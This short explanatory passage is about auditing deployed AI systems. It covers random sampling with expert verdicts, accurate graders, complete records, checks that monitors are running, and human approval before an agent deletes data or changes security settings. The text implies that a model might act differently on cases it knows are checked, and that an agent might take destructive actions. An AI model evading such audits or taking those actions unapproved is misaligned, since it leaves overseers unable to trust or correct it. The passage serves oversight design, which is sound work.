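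Randomized audits suit deployed AI best, because live use keeps producing new cases and a model can't reliably tell which ones someone will check. Random samples with expert verdicts can measure failures that occur in 1% of conversations, and an accurate grader makes this cheaper. The company needs complete records, a separate check that its monitors are running, and judges who don't miss the same failures the grader does. Random human checks are too expensive to give a useful guarantee about a failure that happens once in a million conversations. The company has to search for such failures directly and limit the damage each one can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes data or changes a security setting.
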